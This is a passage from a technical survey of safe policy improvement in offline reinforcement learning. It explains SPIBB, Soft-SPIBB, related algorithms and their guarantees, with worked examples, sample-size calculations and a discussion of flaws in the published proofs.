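As with the robust baseline regret, checking this condition for even one policy is NP-hard, so SPIBB replaces the condition with a rule based on counts. Galesloot and colleagues point out that the algorithm never constructs the uncertainty set $\Xi$, which is used only to state the guarantee.

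### The algorithm

SPIBB needs the dataset, the baseline and a count threshold $N_\wedge$. It works as follows:

1. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ observations as bootstrapped.
2. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, compute the value of every action under the current policy in the estimated model.
3. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every bootstrapped action.
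4. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions, and give the whole sum to the one with the highest value.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy, and stop when the policy no longer changes.

This is ordinary policy iteration with a restricted improvement step. Laroche and colleagues prove that it converges to the policy that performs best in the estimated model among those that agree with the baseline on the bootstrapped pairs.

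SPIBB can change the baseline policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well observed. If only one is, step 4 assigns that action its baseline probability. A threshold of zero gives Basic RL, and a very high threshold gives the baseline.

In the running example with $N_\wedge=10$, only r is bootstrapped, so it keeps its probability of 0.02. The other 0.98 goes to m, which has a higher estimated rate than u. The new policy's true value is

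$$0.98\times0.65+0.02\times0.40=0.645,$$

compared with 0.607 for the baseline. With $N_\wedge=100$, m is bootstrapped too, u has nothing to compete with, and SPIBB returns the baseline. Any threshold from 5 to 60 gives the same policy as 10. Unlike RaMDP's $\kappa$, the threshold does not depend on the units of reward.

If we redraw the outcomes with the counts fixed, u has a higher estimated rate than m in about a quarter of the redraws. SPIBB then puts probability 0.98 on u and earns 0.596, slightly below the baseline, so $N_\wedge=10$ does not give strict safety with $\zeta=0$. This is the worst SPIBB can do, and its 1%-CVaR is therefore also 0.596, compared with 0.40 for Basic RL and about 0.56 for RaMDP with $\kappa=1$.

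The doubtful estimate for r still enters the policy's estimated value in step 2, and in a longer problem it would affect the values of earlier states. However, its weight is now fixed at 0.02, and the planner cannot increase it by changing the policy in this state. The overestimate of 0.35 that caused Basic RL's error therefore adds only 0.007 to the estimated value.

### Dropping rare actions that look bad

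The original algorithm, $\Pi_b$-SPIBB, copies the baseline's probabilities for rarely observed actions, even when their estimated values are very low. Laroche and colleagues therefore propose a variant, $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB, that may lower the probability of a bootstrapped action but never raise it. Its improvement step goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. Each bootstrapped action gets at most its baseline probability, and the first well-observed action gets all the remaining probability.

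Their example has four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Bootstrapped | $\Pi_b$-SPIBB | $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| $a_4$ | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

$\Pi_b$-SPIBB keeps $a_1$ at 0.1 and $a_4$ at 0.2, and gives the combined 0.7 of $a_2$ and $a_3$ to $a_3$. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB first gives $a_4$, which has the highest estimate, its maximum of 0.2. It then gives the remaining 0.8 to $a_3$, which is well observed, so $a_1$ gets nothing. The estimated values are 2.6 for the baseline, 3.0 for $\Pi_b$-SPIBB and 3.2 for $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB. Basic RL would put all the probability on $a_4$, for an estimated value of 4.

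In the running example, r has the highest estimate, so $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB keeps r at its baseline probability and both versions give the same policy. If only one of r's four trials had succeeded, $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB would instead play m every time and earn 0.65.

Only $\Pi_b$-SPIBB has a safety proof. The variant can drop an action because it looks bad, but this uses the very estimate that the method is meant to avoid relying on, and the action may be better than its few records suggest. The change in the policy can also be large. If the baseline took one action 9 times in some state and another action 11 times, then with $N_\wedge=10$ the variant can move nearly half of the probability from the first action to the second based on 9 records of the first.

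Even so, the variant was safer and performed better on average in most of Laroche and colleagues' tests. This is likely because a reasonable baseline takes good actions more often than bad ones, so an action that is rare and looks bad probably is bad.

### Why only the well-observed choices need accurate estimates

It is not obvious why $\Pi_b$-SPIBB is safe. The new policy still visits rarely observed state-action pairs, where the estimated model may be badly wrong, and we would expect errors there to make the estimated return inaccurate.

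Laroche and colleagues' proof avoids this by grouping decisions into longer units. A long action begins with one well-observed action. In each state that follows, the baseline draws an action as usual. If that action is bootstrapped, the long action continues with it. If it is well-observed, the long action ends, and the new policy chooses which well-observed action to take. Every policy that SPIBB may return amounts to a way of choosing among these long actions. Such a long action is called an option, and an MDP whose actions vary in length is called a semi-MDP.

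Each long action has at least $N_\wedge$ samples. Suppose the data contain 50 records of an action that leads to 25 different states, and the baseline then takes a rare action in each of them. There may be only two records of each rare action, but there are 50 records of taking the first action and then following the baseline. These show where such a stretch ends and how much reward it collects. The new policy never chooses between the rare actions, so we don't need to know which is better.

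The usual L1 bound now applies to the long actions, with a count of at least $N_\wedge$ for each. It limits the error in the estimated return of every policy SPIBB may return to some amount $B$, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_\wedge}$. The baseline is one of these policies, and the learned policy $\pi$ is the best of them in the estimated model. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\rho(\pi,M^*)\;\ge\;\rho(\pi,\hat M)-B\;\ge\;\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)-B\;\ge\;\rho(\pi_b,M^*)-2B.$$

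This gives safe policy improvement with $\zeta=2B$, or a smaller $\zeta$ if the estimated model predicts a gain. The error depends on a threshold that the user sets, whereas for Basic RL it depends on the smallest count in the dataset, which is often zero. However, $B$ is useful only at very high thresholds.

The proof requires that the baseline collected the data. If another policy did, the data would show the consequences of that policy's rare actions instead of the baseline's.

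One step of the published proof is also loose. It treats whole recorded stretches as the samples, but the algorithm combines single-step estimates, which need a default value for state-action pairs with no record. If a well-observed action leads to many states that the data visit only once each, most of the baseline's possible actions in those states have no record. A pessimistic default then makes the first action's estimated value lower than the recorded stretches would give. This effect fades once $N_\wedge$ is large compared with the number of state-action pairs, which is normally also required for the guarantee to be informative.

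### What SPIBB gives up

Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that $\Pi_b$-SPIBB does not solve their original problem. Some policies outside its restricted set also satisfy the condition on $\zeta$, and one of them may have a higher estimated return. $\Pi_b$-SPIBB also does not maximise the worst-case return or the guaranteed improvement over the baseline.

SPIBB cannot exploit a good action that the baseline rarely takes. Suppose r had succeeded in all nine of its trials. The exact one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate would be above 0.71, which is higher than the estimate for m. SPIBB with $N_\wedge=10$ would still play r with the baseline's probability of 0.02. After a tenth trial, whatever its outcome, r would have the highest estimate of the three actions and SPIBB would play it every time.

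SPIBB does better on the two-state example that the acceptance test failed, where the baseline's second action was worth either 10 or −10. If both actions in the first state are well observed, SPIBB takes the better one and gains 1. In the second state it keeps the baseline's behaviour, whichever of the two values that has.

One way to reduce this drawback is to bootstrap fewer pairs. Engelen and colleagues do this by comparing the threshold with their pooled counts. At $N_\wedge=10$, for example, two pairs with six records each are no longer bootstrapped once pooled, because their combined count is 12. The safety proof still holds because pooling only merges repetitions of the same experiment.

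SPIBB can also rule out some actions without using any data. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, a program can compute each action's value in the best and worst cases. An action is useless if its best-case value is lower than another action's worst-case value.

### A budget instead of a threshold

The jump between nine trials and ten comes from sorting pairs into two groups. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows changes to any action's probability but charges more for uncertain actions. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

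$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\;\le\;\epsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is the radius and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Moving probability from one action to another costs the amount moved times the sum of the two radii.

$\Pi_b$-SPIBB is the special case in which every bootstrapped pair has an infinite radius and every other pair has a radius of $\epsilon/2$. The infinite radius prevents any change to the probability of a bootstrapped action. All other changes fit within the budget, because the absolute changes in a state's probabilities never add up to more than 2.

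Nadjahi and colleagues give two algorithms for the improvement step. The exact version solves a small linear program in each state. The approximate version repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest value to the action with the largest gain in value per unit of radius, until it has used up the budget or only the best action is left to take from. In their timing test, the approximate version ran faster than $\Pi_b$-SPIBB and took about twice as long as Basic RL.

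In the running example, the radii at $\delta=0.1$ are 0.20 for u, 0.37 for m and 1.43 for r. Moving probability from u to m costs 0.57 per unit and raises the estimated success rate by 0.10. Moving it from u to r costs 1.63 per unit and raises the estimate by 0.15, which is a worse return on the budget. The exact version therefore fills up m first:

| Budget ε | u | m | r | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
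| 0 (baseline) | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.607 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.624 |
| 0.435 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.512 |
| 1.7 (Basic RL) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |

A budget of 0.435 gives the same policy as SPIBB with $N_\wedge=10$. A smaller budget gives part of the improvement, which no threshold can do here. A larger budget moves probability to r and makes the policy worse than the baseline. Like the threshold, the budget is not measured in units of reward and needs tuning.

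Several online algorithms, such as trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), also keep each new policy close to the previous one. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves that suitable limits of this kind guarantee steady improvement when the agent learns online. Nadjahi and colleagues explain why the approach doesn't suit a fixed dataset. Keeping every new policy close to the baseline is too strict, because it ignores how much data supports each change. If each policy only has to stay close to the latest one, many small steps eventually lead to the same policy as Basic RL.

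### An assumption that fails when paths branch

Soft-SPIBB changes the probabilities of uncertain actions, so the argument about long actions no longer protects it. Nadjahi and colleagues' safety proof for the full algorithm needs an additional assumption. There must be a constant $c<1/\gamma$ such that, for every state-action pair,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(s',a')\big]\;\le\;c\,e(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the baseline's action there. In words, the expected radius may grow by a factor of at most $c$ from one step to the next.

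The assumption bounds the total error in an action's estimated value. This error includes the action's own radius, plus $\gamma$ times the expected radius one step later, plus $\gamma^2$ times the expected radius two steps later, and so on. If the expected radius grows by a factor of at most $c$ per step, each term is at most $c\gamma<1$ times the previous one, and the sum is at most $e(s,a)/(1-c\gamma)$. Without such a limit, a well-observed action could lead to a region with hardly any data, and its own radius would not account for the errors there.

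In the master's thesis *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Scholl (2021) showed that the assumption is false in general. In the published counterexample, a starting state has a single action, which leads to one of $n$ further states with equal probability. If the data contain $N$ records of that action, each of the $n$ states has about $N/n$ records. The radius shrinks as one over the square root of the count, so it is about $\sqrt n$ times larger after the step than before.

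An uneven split increases the expected radius further. With $n=2$ and 100 records, the radius grows by a factor of 1.41 if the records split 50 and 50, and by 2.1 if they split 90 and 10. At $\gamma=0.95$ the assumption requires this factor to be below 1.053. Two branches are therefore enough to violate the assumption, whatever the data, at any discount factor above about 0.71. The argument still holds if each of the $n$ terminal states in the counterexample is given one more action, so that there is something left to estimate there, because the counts stay the same.

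The assumption also fails outside artificial cases. Scholl and colleagues checked it on the randomly generated MDPs that Nadjahi and colleagues had used in their tests. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset for which it held at every state-action pair. This is expected, because each action in those MDPs can lead to four different states.

The counterexample invalidates the proof of Soft-SPIBB's guarantee, so a user who chose the algorithm for that guarantee does not have it. The counterexample does not show that Soft-SPIBB is dangerous, and the algorithm did well in tests both before and after the discovery.

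### The corrected algorithm

Nadjahi and colleagues proved a second theorem, which doesn't need the assumption but covers only policies that pass an extra test. Scholl and colleagues corrected this theorem and changed the algorithm to match.

The proof uses an exact formula for the difference between two policies. The gain of a new policy over the baseline is the discounted sum, over the states that the new policy visits, of

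$$\sum_a Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\,\big[\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is the true value of taking action $a$ and following the baseline afterwards. The learner has only an estimate of these values. The corrected algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, requires the sum to be at least zero in every state when computed with the estimates. The true sum can then be negative only because of estimation errors. Each error is at most a radius times $V_{max}$, so the budget limits their total effect to $\epsilon V_{max}$ in each state. Adding this up over all future steps gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

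$$\rho(\pi,M^*)\;\ge\;\rho(\pi_b,M^*)-\frac{\epsilon\,V_{max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The correction to the theorem changes where the estimates come from. Nadjahi and colleagues took them from the estimated model and applied Hoeffding's inequality, which holds only for averages of independent observations. A value computed from a model is not such an average. Scholl and colleagues instead average the returns observed in the data after each occurrence of the pair. These returns still have to be independent, which is not strictly true when several come from the same trajectory. $V_{max}$ also has to bound every return, not just the expected return.

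The radius can also be smaller, because the proof uses only one number per state-action pair, the value of following the baseline afterwards. The radius therefore contains $\log(2|S||A|/\delta)$, without the factor of $2^{|S|}$ that comes from estimating a whole distribution.

In the running example, the two kinds of radius are equal, and subtracting 0.5 from every outcome makes $V_{max}=0.5$. With no later steps, the loss is guaranteed to be at most half the budget $\epsilon$. A user who will accept a loss of 0.02 must set $\epsilon=0.04$, which lets the algorithm move only 7 percentage points from u to m. The true gain from this move is 0.0035.

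Another drawback of the extra test is that it evaluates each action as if the baseline would make all later decisions. Suppose an action leads to a state where the baseline makes a poor choice that the new policy would correct. The action may look worse than the alternatives under the baseline's values, and the test can then block the new policy from both taking the action and correcting the later choice, even with unlimited data. Nadjahi and colleagues considered the condition too conservative, so they looked for a theorem without it.

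Scholl and colleagues also adapted the idea behind $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB in Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. Lowering the probability of an uncertain action therefore uses none of the budget. The algorithm has no safety proof, for the same reason as $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB, but it performed best of the whole family in their tests.

### When nobody has the baseline

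All these methods need the baseline's probabilities. A company usually has them if software made the decisions, but doctors or call-centre staff leave a record of what they did, not of how likely they were to do it. Simão and colleagues estimate the baseline by the observed frequencies:

$$\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of records that start in state $s$. States with no records get equal probabilities for all actions. In the running example, the estimates are 0.758 for u, 0.227 for m and 0.015 for r, close to the true 0.76, 0.22 and 0.02. With $N_\wedge=10$, SPIBB then puts 0.985 on m and 0.015 on r, for a true value of 0.646.

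In any visited state, using the estimated baseline also makes SPIBB assign zero probability to actions that the data do not contain, whereas with the true baseline it keeps taking them as often as the baseline does.

For the safety proof, Simão and colleagues split the comparison in two. The first part compares the new policy with the estimated baseline. They argue that the estimated baseline could itself have produced the data, and was in fact more likely to do so than the true one, so the guarantee for a known baseline applies. The second part compares the estimated baseline with the true one. With $n$ recorded trajectories, it adds at most

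$$\frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

to the allowed loss $\zeta$, and the failure probability rises from $\delta$ to $\delta+2\delta'$.

No choice of threshold can reduce this additional loss. Simão and colleagues point out that otherwise one could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and receive a guarantee of near-optimal performance.

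The loss depends on the number of trajectories because the steps within one trajectory are not independent. A few very long trajectories may contain many transitions and still poorly represent the states the baseline usually visits. With 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta'=0.05$, reducing the additional loss to the size of one maximal reward takes about 250,000 trajectories.

Two steps of the proof are informal. First, it applies the guarantee for a known baseline, which assumes a policy fixed before the data are seen, to an estimated baseline that depends on the data. Second, Simão and colleagues assert without proof that this dependence brings the estimated baseline's visits closer to those in the dataset than if the baseline had been estimated from independent data. Both steps are plausible, but the result is less secure than the one for a known baseline. It also only carries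 over any guarantee an algorithm already has, so it does not fix the flaw in the original Soft-SPIBB.

In practice, using an estimated baseline lowers performance only slightly on small problems, unless there are very few trajectories. On randomly generated MDPs, SPIBB even had a slightly higher average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that the errors in the estimate do not cancel out, because the new policy benefits when the estimate by chance overestimates the probability of good actions, while the planner can often avoid states where it does so for bad ones.

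## How many observations the SPIBB guarantee needs

The safety theorem for $\Pi_b$-SPIBB gives the allowed loss as a formula, so a user can work out what a particular threshold guarantees. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy $\pi$ falls short of the baseline by at most

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\rho(\pi,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big].$$

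The square root is the L1 radius for a long action with exactly $N_\wedge$ records, the fewest that SPIBB relies on. Its logarithm is the one from the uncertainty set, with the extra factor of 2 for estimated rewards. $V_{max}$ turns an error in probabilities into an error in return, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the errors over all future steps. The 4 combines a factor of 2 because the estimated returns of both policies can be wrong, and another because each can be wrong through the rewards as well as the transitions. The bracket is the improvement under the estimated model, which offsets part of the possible loss.

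### The bound at practical thresholds

In the 25-state gridworld of Laroche and colleagues, no return exceeds 1, so $V_{max}=1$. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.1$, the logarithm is 24.9. At $N_\wedge=10$ the radius is 2.23, and multiplying it by $4/0.05=80$ gives a permitted loss of up to 179. The predicted improvement can lower this by at most 1. No policy can lose more than 1 in this gridworld, so the guarantee is empty. The radius alone shows this, since it exceeds 2, the largest possible $L_1$ distance between two probability distributions.

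Published experiments mostly use thresholds between 5 and 20. Laroche and colleagues also tried values up to 100, and at 100 the formula still gives 56.

Ignoring the predicted improvement and solving for the threshold gives

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

For a loss of at most 0.1, the guarantee requires 31.9 million observations of every state-action pair that SPIBB can change. The discount factor multiplies the requirement by 400, and the small allowed loss multiplies it by another 100. Even if a better proof reduced the logarithm to 1, the threshold would still be 1.28 million observations.

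Laroche and colleagues also state a condition for Basic RL to be safe, with an 8 in place of the 32. This gives about 8.0 million observations, but every state-action pair in the MDP must have that many. The SPIBB figure is four times larger because its proof allows twice as much error in each policy's value. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that this doubling is unnecessary. Without it, SPIBB would also need about 8.0 million.

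A large predicted improvement somewhat reduces the number of observations needed. The best policy in the gridworld earns 0.6 and the baseline earns 0.4. If the estimated model predicts the full gain of 0.2, then 3.5 million observations per pair guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, and 8.0 million guarantee no loss at all. The largest gridworld datasets had 10,000 trajectories. A return of 0.4 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 18 steps, so such a dataset probably contains a few hundred thousand transitions, far fewer than the guarantee needs for a single pair.

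### An empirical test of the guarantees

Scholl and colleagues tested whether any of the provably safe algorithms could give both a useful guarantee and a useful policy. They used Wet Chicken, a simulated river with 25 positions and five actions. A boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but it returns to the start if it goes over. Returns lie between 0 and 80. The baseline earns 29.5, and the best policy earns 43.1.

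They were willing to accept a guaranteed loss of 8. For $\Pi_b$-SPIBB they calculated a threshold of 1,832,114 observations and left the algorithm out of the test because it would have returned the baseline. That threshold matches the formula at $\delta=0.95$, but at the $\delta=0.05$ they intended, it is about 2.07 million. The largest dataset in the test had one million steps, so no state-action pair could have reached either threshold.

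This left Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which is the corrected algorithm with a budget, and DUIPI, which subtracts a multiple of each value's estimated standard deviation. Scholl and colleagues set the parameters of both so that their guarantees should hold in at least 99% of runs. They ran Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB with two kinds of radius, one from Hoeffding's inequality and one that uses the variance of the recorded returns. The table gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs.

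| Steps in the data | Budget, Hoeffding | Budget, variance-based | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The budget algorithm guarantees 21.5 in every row, because the user fixes the budget $\epsilon=0.01$ in advance. More data allow larger changes to the policy but do not tighten the guarantee. With 10,000 records of each of two actions, the Hoeffding version can move only about 11 percentage points of probability from one to the other. A complete switch takes about 810,000 records of each, which explains the slow progress in the first column.

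Halving the allowed loss raised the guarantee to 25.5 but lowered the Hoeffding result at one million steps from 32.1 to 30.9. Raising the confidence level by reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 lowered the Hoeffding result much less, from 32.1 to 31.9.

DUIPI was the only method whose guaranteed value ever exceeded the baseline's 29.5, but its guarantee rests on approximations, so it is weaker evidence than a proof. None of the guarantees failed in any run, although a 1% failure rate would have allowed about 100 failures in 10,000 runs, so all of them were probably looser than necessary.

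### Two successors for every choice

The factor $2^{|S|}$ comes from estimating a distribution over all possible next states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) try to avoid it by rewriting the model so that every choice has at most two possible next states.

Suppose an action leads to states A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the rewritten model, the action leads to A with probability 0.5 and to an artificial state with probability 0.5. The artificial state then leads to B with probability $0.3/0.5=0.6$ and to C with probability 0.4. Artificial states have no rewards, no discounting and only one action, so every policy has the same return as before.

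The same rewriting applies to the records. If 100 records split 50, 30 and 20 across three outcomes, the first decision has 50 successes in 100 and the second has 30 in 50. Multiplying the estimates recovers the original frequencies. The rewriting appears only in the proof, so a user runs ordinary SPIBB with a lower threshold.

With two outcomes, $2^{|S|}$ becomes 4. The rewritten model has more states, up to $|S|^2|A|$, but the number of states enters only through the logarithm, which becomes

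$$\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

In the 25-state gridworld, this lowers the threshold for a loss of 0.1 from 31.9 million to 17.4 million. Wienhöft and colleagues lower it further, to about 12.5 million, by replacing the L1 inequality with an interval from a beta distribution. That version assumes a uniform prior on each probability, so its guarantee depends on that prior, as guarantees from credible sets do.

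The reduction in required observations grows with the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues describe it as a factor of 10 at around 100 states, but their formulas give 4.8 for the first version and about 6.3 for the second. They acknowledge that more than 10 million observations per pair is still infeasible.

The proof also appears to have a gap. It treats an action as having two possible outcomes, but the artificial states offer no choice of action, so the long action continues through them and can end in any of the original next states. For an action with 100 equally likely next states, the L1 error averages about $7.9/\sqrt N$ and typically exceeds the proof's radius of $5.7/\sqrt N$. This argument therefore does not establish the theorem, though the theorem may still be true because the L1 error usually overstates the error in value.

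Wienhöft and colleagues started from a small tuned threshold, computed the corresponding $\zeta$, and ran SPIBB with the lower thresholds that their formulas give for the same $\zeta$. In the gridworld, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. At such thresholds, $\zeta$ is far too large for the guarantee to be useful, so this result is evidence only that a lower threshold worked well.

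### Pooling records and removing actions

Pooling observations across pairs helps each pair reach the required threshold sooner, but does not change the threshold. If all 100 pairs in a gridworld had the same unknown probabilities, 31.9 million observations in total would be enough, instead of 31.9 million for each pair.

Engelen and colleagues measured the practical effect on five simulated tasks, with 1,024 runs each. In the gridworld and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, pooling reduced the data needed for a given performance by more than a factor of 100. Removing useless actions before learning reduced it by up to a factor of 100 in a taxi task and a version of Pac-Man. A more exact way of finding useless actions was impractical, because one solver took six hours to examine a single pair and another had not finished after twelve.

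These savings depend on the task. Pac-Man had no shared probabilities, and removing actions made no difference in three of the five tasks. The guarantees also remained weak, even though the thresholds of 200 and 1,000 were much higher than usual. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the allowed loss was 41.4 at the threshold of 200 and 19.1 at 1,000.

Pooling also means that one bad estimate affects many pairs at once, and in some tasks the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that every such loss was within the allowed $\zeta$, but $\zeta$ is so large that this is a weak test. Raising the threshold to 1,000 largely removed the problem in rock-paper-scissors.

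### Changing the policy only at decision points

A much larger saving comes from Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*. Their algorithm, Decision Points RL (DPRL), changes the policy only in states where at least one action meets two conditions:

1. The action has at least $N_\wedge$ records.
2. The average return recorded after the action is at least the average return recorded from that state.

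These states are the decision points. DPRL plans over them, choosing only among the actions that meet both conditions, and leaves every other state to the baseline. It needs someone or something, such as a doctor, that can act when it defers, but it does not need the baseline's probabilities.

In the running example with $N_\wedge=10$, the average success rate over all 264 records is 0.625. Action u falls below this average and r has too few records, so DPRL always plays m and earns 0.65. SPIBB earns 0.645 because it keeps playing r 2% of the time.

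DPRL can also identify a good action when the states it leads to are individually rare in the data. In one example, an action leads to many different states, each with few records but nearly all with good outcomes. A method that penalises every rare state avoids this action. DPRL averages the returns that followed the action and so rates it as good.

With $C$ as the number of pairs that have at least $N_\wedge$ records, the guaranteed loss is at most

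$$\frac{V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{C}{\delta}}.$$

Sharma and colleagues emphasise that $C$ can be much smaller than $|S||A|$, but this makes little difference in the gridworld. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires about 276,000 observations if all 100 state-action pairs count towards $C$, and 184,000 if only 10 do. The 2019 theorem requires 115 times as many observations as the 276,000 needed here. Smaller constants account for a factor of 32 in this improvement, and the logarithm for only 3.6. DPRL benefits mainly from comparing average returns under the baseline, which does not require accurate estimates of whole distributions.

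Like the extra test in Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, DPRL can exclude an action that would improve the return only after a later correction. DPRL's guarantee also doesn't apply to SPIBB, which is a different algorithm.

The following table compares the guarantees at $V_{max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.1$, with four actions and no predicted improvement.

| Guarantee | Loss at $N_\wedge=10$, 25 states | Records per pair for a loss of 0.1, 25 states | Records per pair for a loss of 0.1, 100 states |
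|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, 2019 theorem | 179 | 31.9 million | 100 million |
| Two successors | 132 | 17.4 million | 20.9 million |
| Two successors, beta distribution | 72 | 12.5 million | 15.9 million |
| Decision points, all pairs counted | 17 | 0.28 million | 0.33 million |

Sharma and colleagues also have a version for continuous states, which counts records within a chosen distance of the current state and adds a term to the bound to account for differences between these neighbours. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, with $N_\wedge=50$, its policy followed the clinicians' more than 95% of the time and was the only one in the comparison with a higher estimated value than theirs. That estimate came from past records rather than a trial, but a policy with so few changes is at least practical for a doctor to review.

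### Choosing a threshold when the bound is uninformative

With ordinary amounts of data, then, a SPIBB user has to choose $N_\wedge$ without help from the theorem. Published values offer a starting point. Scholl and colleagues settled on 7 for Wet Chicken and 10 for randomly generated MDPs. In the gridworld, Laroche and colleagues found $\Pi_b$-SPIBB slightly unsafe only with a low threshold and just 10 trajectories. When a random policy had collected the data, thresholds of 10 or less were not completely safe with 20 trajectories or fewer. But these researchers could measure true performance in a simulator. A user who has only records could proceed as follows:

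1. Compute $\zeta$ for the highest threshold at which SPIBB would still change the policy. If this loss is acceptable, use that threshold and skip the remaining steps.
2. Set aside part of the trajectories for a final test.
3. Draw a range of plausible models from a posterior based on the remaining data. In each model, simulate the baseline to produce many datasets of the real size, and run SPIBB on them with thresholds such as 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.
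4. Choose the lowest threshold whose 1%-CVaR stays within the acceptable loss in all or nearly all of the models.
5. Run SPIBB on the real training data with this threshold, and ask someone who knows the system to review the states where the policy changes.
6. Test the new policy on the trajectories set aside, and keep the baseline if it fails.

Step 3 needs a range of models because the estimated model contains the errors that SPIBB is meant to guard against. In the running example, r succeeds 75% of the time in the estimated model, and Basic RL never falls more than 0.025 below the baseline, so a threshold of zero looks nearly harmless. But in a model where r succeeds 40% of the time, the 1%-CVaR of Basic RL is 0.21 below the baseline.

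For step 6, the user can apply importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's return from the baseline's records. It weights each recorded return by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking the recorded actions to the baseline's. SPIBB with $N_\wedge=10$ plays m with probability 0.98, compared with the baseline's 0.22, so each record of m gets a weight of about 4.5. Records of u get a weight of 0, and records of r keep a weight of 1.

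If the held-out records follow the true rates, about 300 decisions give roughly an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the loss is at most 0.1. Showing no loss at all takes about 4,000 decisions. Both figures are based on a normal approximation for the average.

The test becomes much harder when each trajectory contains many decisions, because the weights multiply. The average squared weight is 4.4 for one such decision and about 2.6 million for ten in a row. Laroche and colleagues benchmarked a method based on this kind of test, and the setting they judged the best compromise had a confidence level of only 10%. In long problems, a cautious small-scale trial may be the only convincing check, where one is possible.

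If a policy passes the final test, the user can claim the loss and confidence level of that test, as long as the held-out data was not used to choose the policy. If the user tests several thresholds on the same held-out data, each test needs a stricter confidence level, for example $\delta$ divided by the number of thresholds.

Without a successful test, the user can claim that the policy departs from the baseline only in states where at least two actions have $N_\wedge$ records each, and can report how SPIBB performed in the simulations. Calling the policy "safe with 90% probability" would be misleading, because at $N_\wedge=10$ the 90% guarantee allows a loss of up to 179.

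## Measuring reliability and average performance on small problems

At the thresholds and penalties that people use in practice, the theorems' bounds on loss are larger than the loss any policy could have, so the evidence for each method comes mainly from simulations. Later studies have largely kept the procedure that Laroche and colleagues used in 2019. Researchers run the baseline in a simulator to produce a dataset, give the same dataset to every method at every setting of its parameter, compute the true performance of each resulting policy, and repeat this thousands of times. The number of repetitions matters most for the 1%-CVaR, which averages only the ten worst policies when there are 1,000 runs.

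The running example gives a small test of this kind. We redraw the outcomes from the true rates and keep the counts at 200, 60 and 4:

| Method | Mean | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Robust plan or full RaMDP, with acceptance test | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Basic RL | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| RaMDP, κ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Robust plan at δ = 0.1, no acceptance test | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SPIBB, N∧ = 10 | 0.63 | 0.596 |

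With the acceptance test, robust planning never gains or loses anything. Without the test, it does well here because four records can never give r a competitive guarantee. The same kind of plan did terribly in the published experiments, and the reasons matter for interpreting those results.

### The 2019 gridworld

Laroche and colleagues run their main test on a 5×5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline policy's performance is 0.4, and the optimal policy's is 0.6. The datasets range from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, with 100,000 repetitions.

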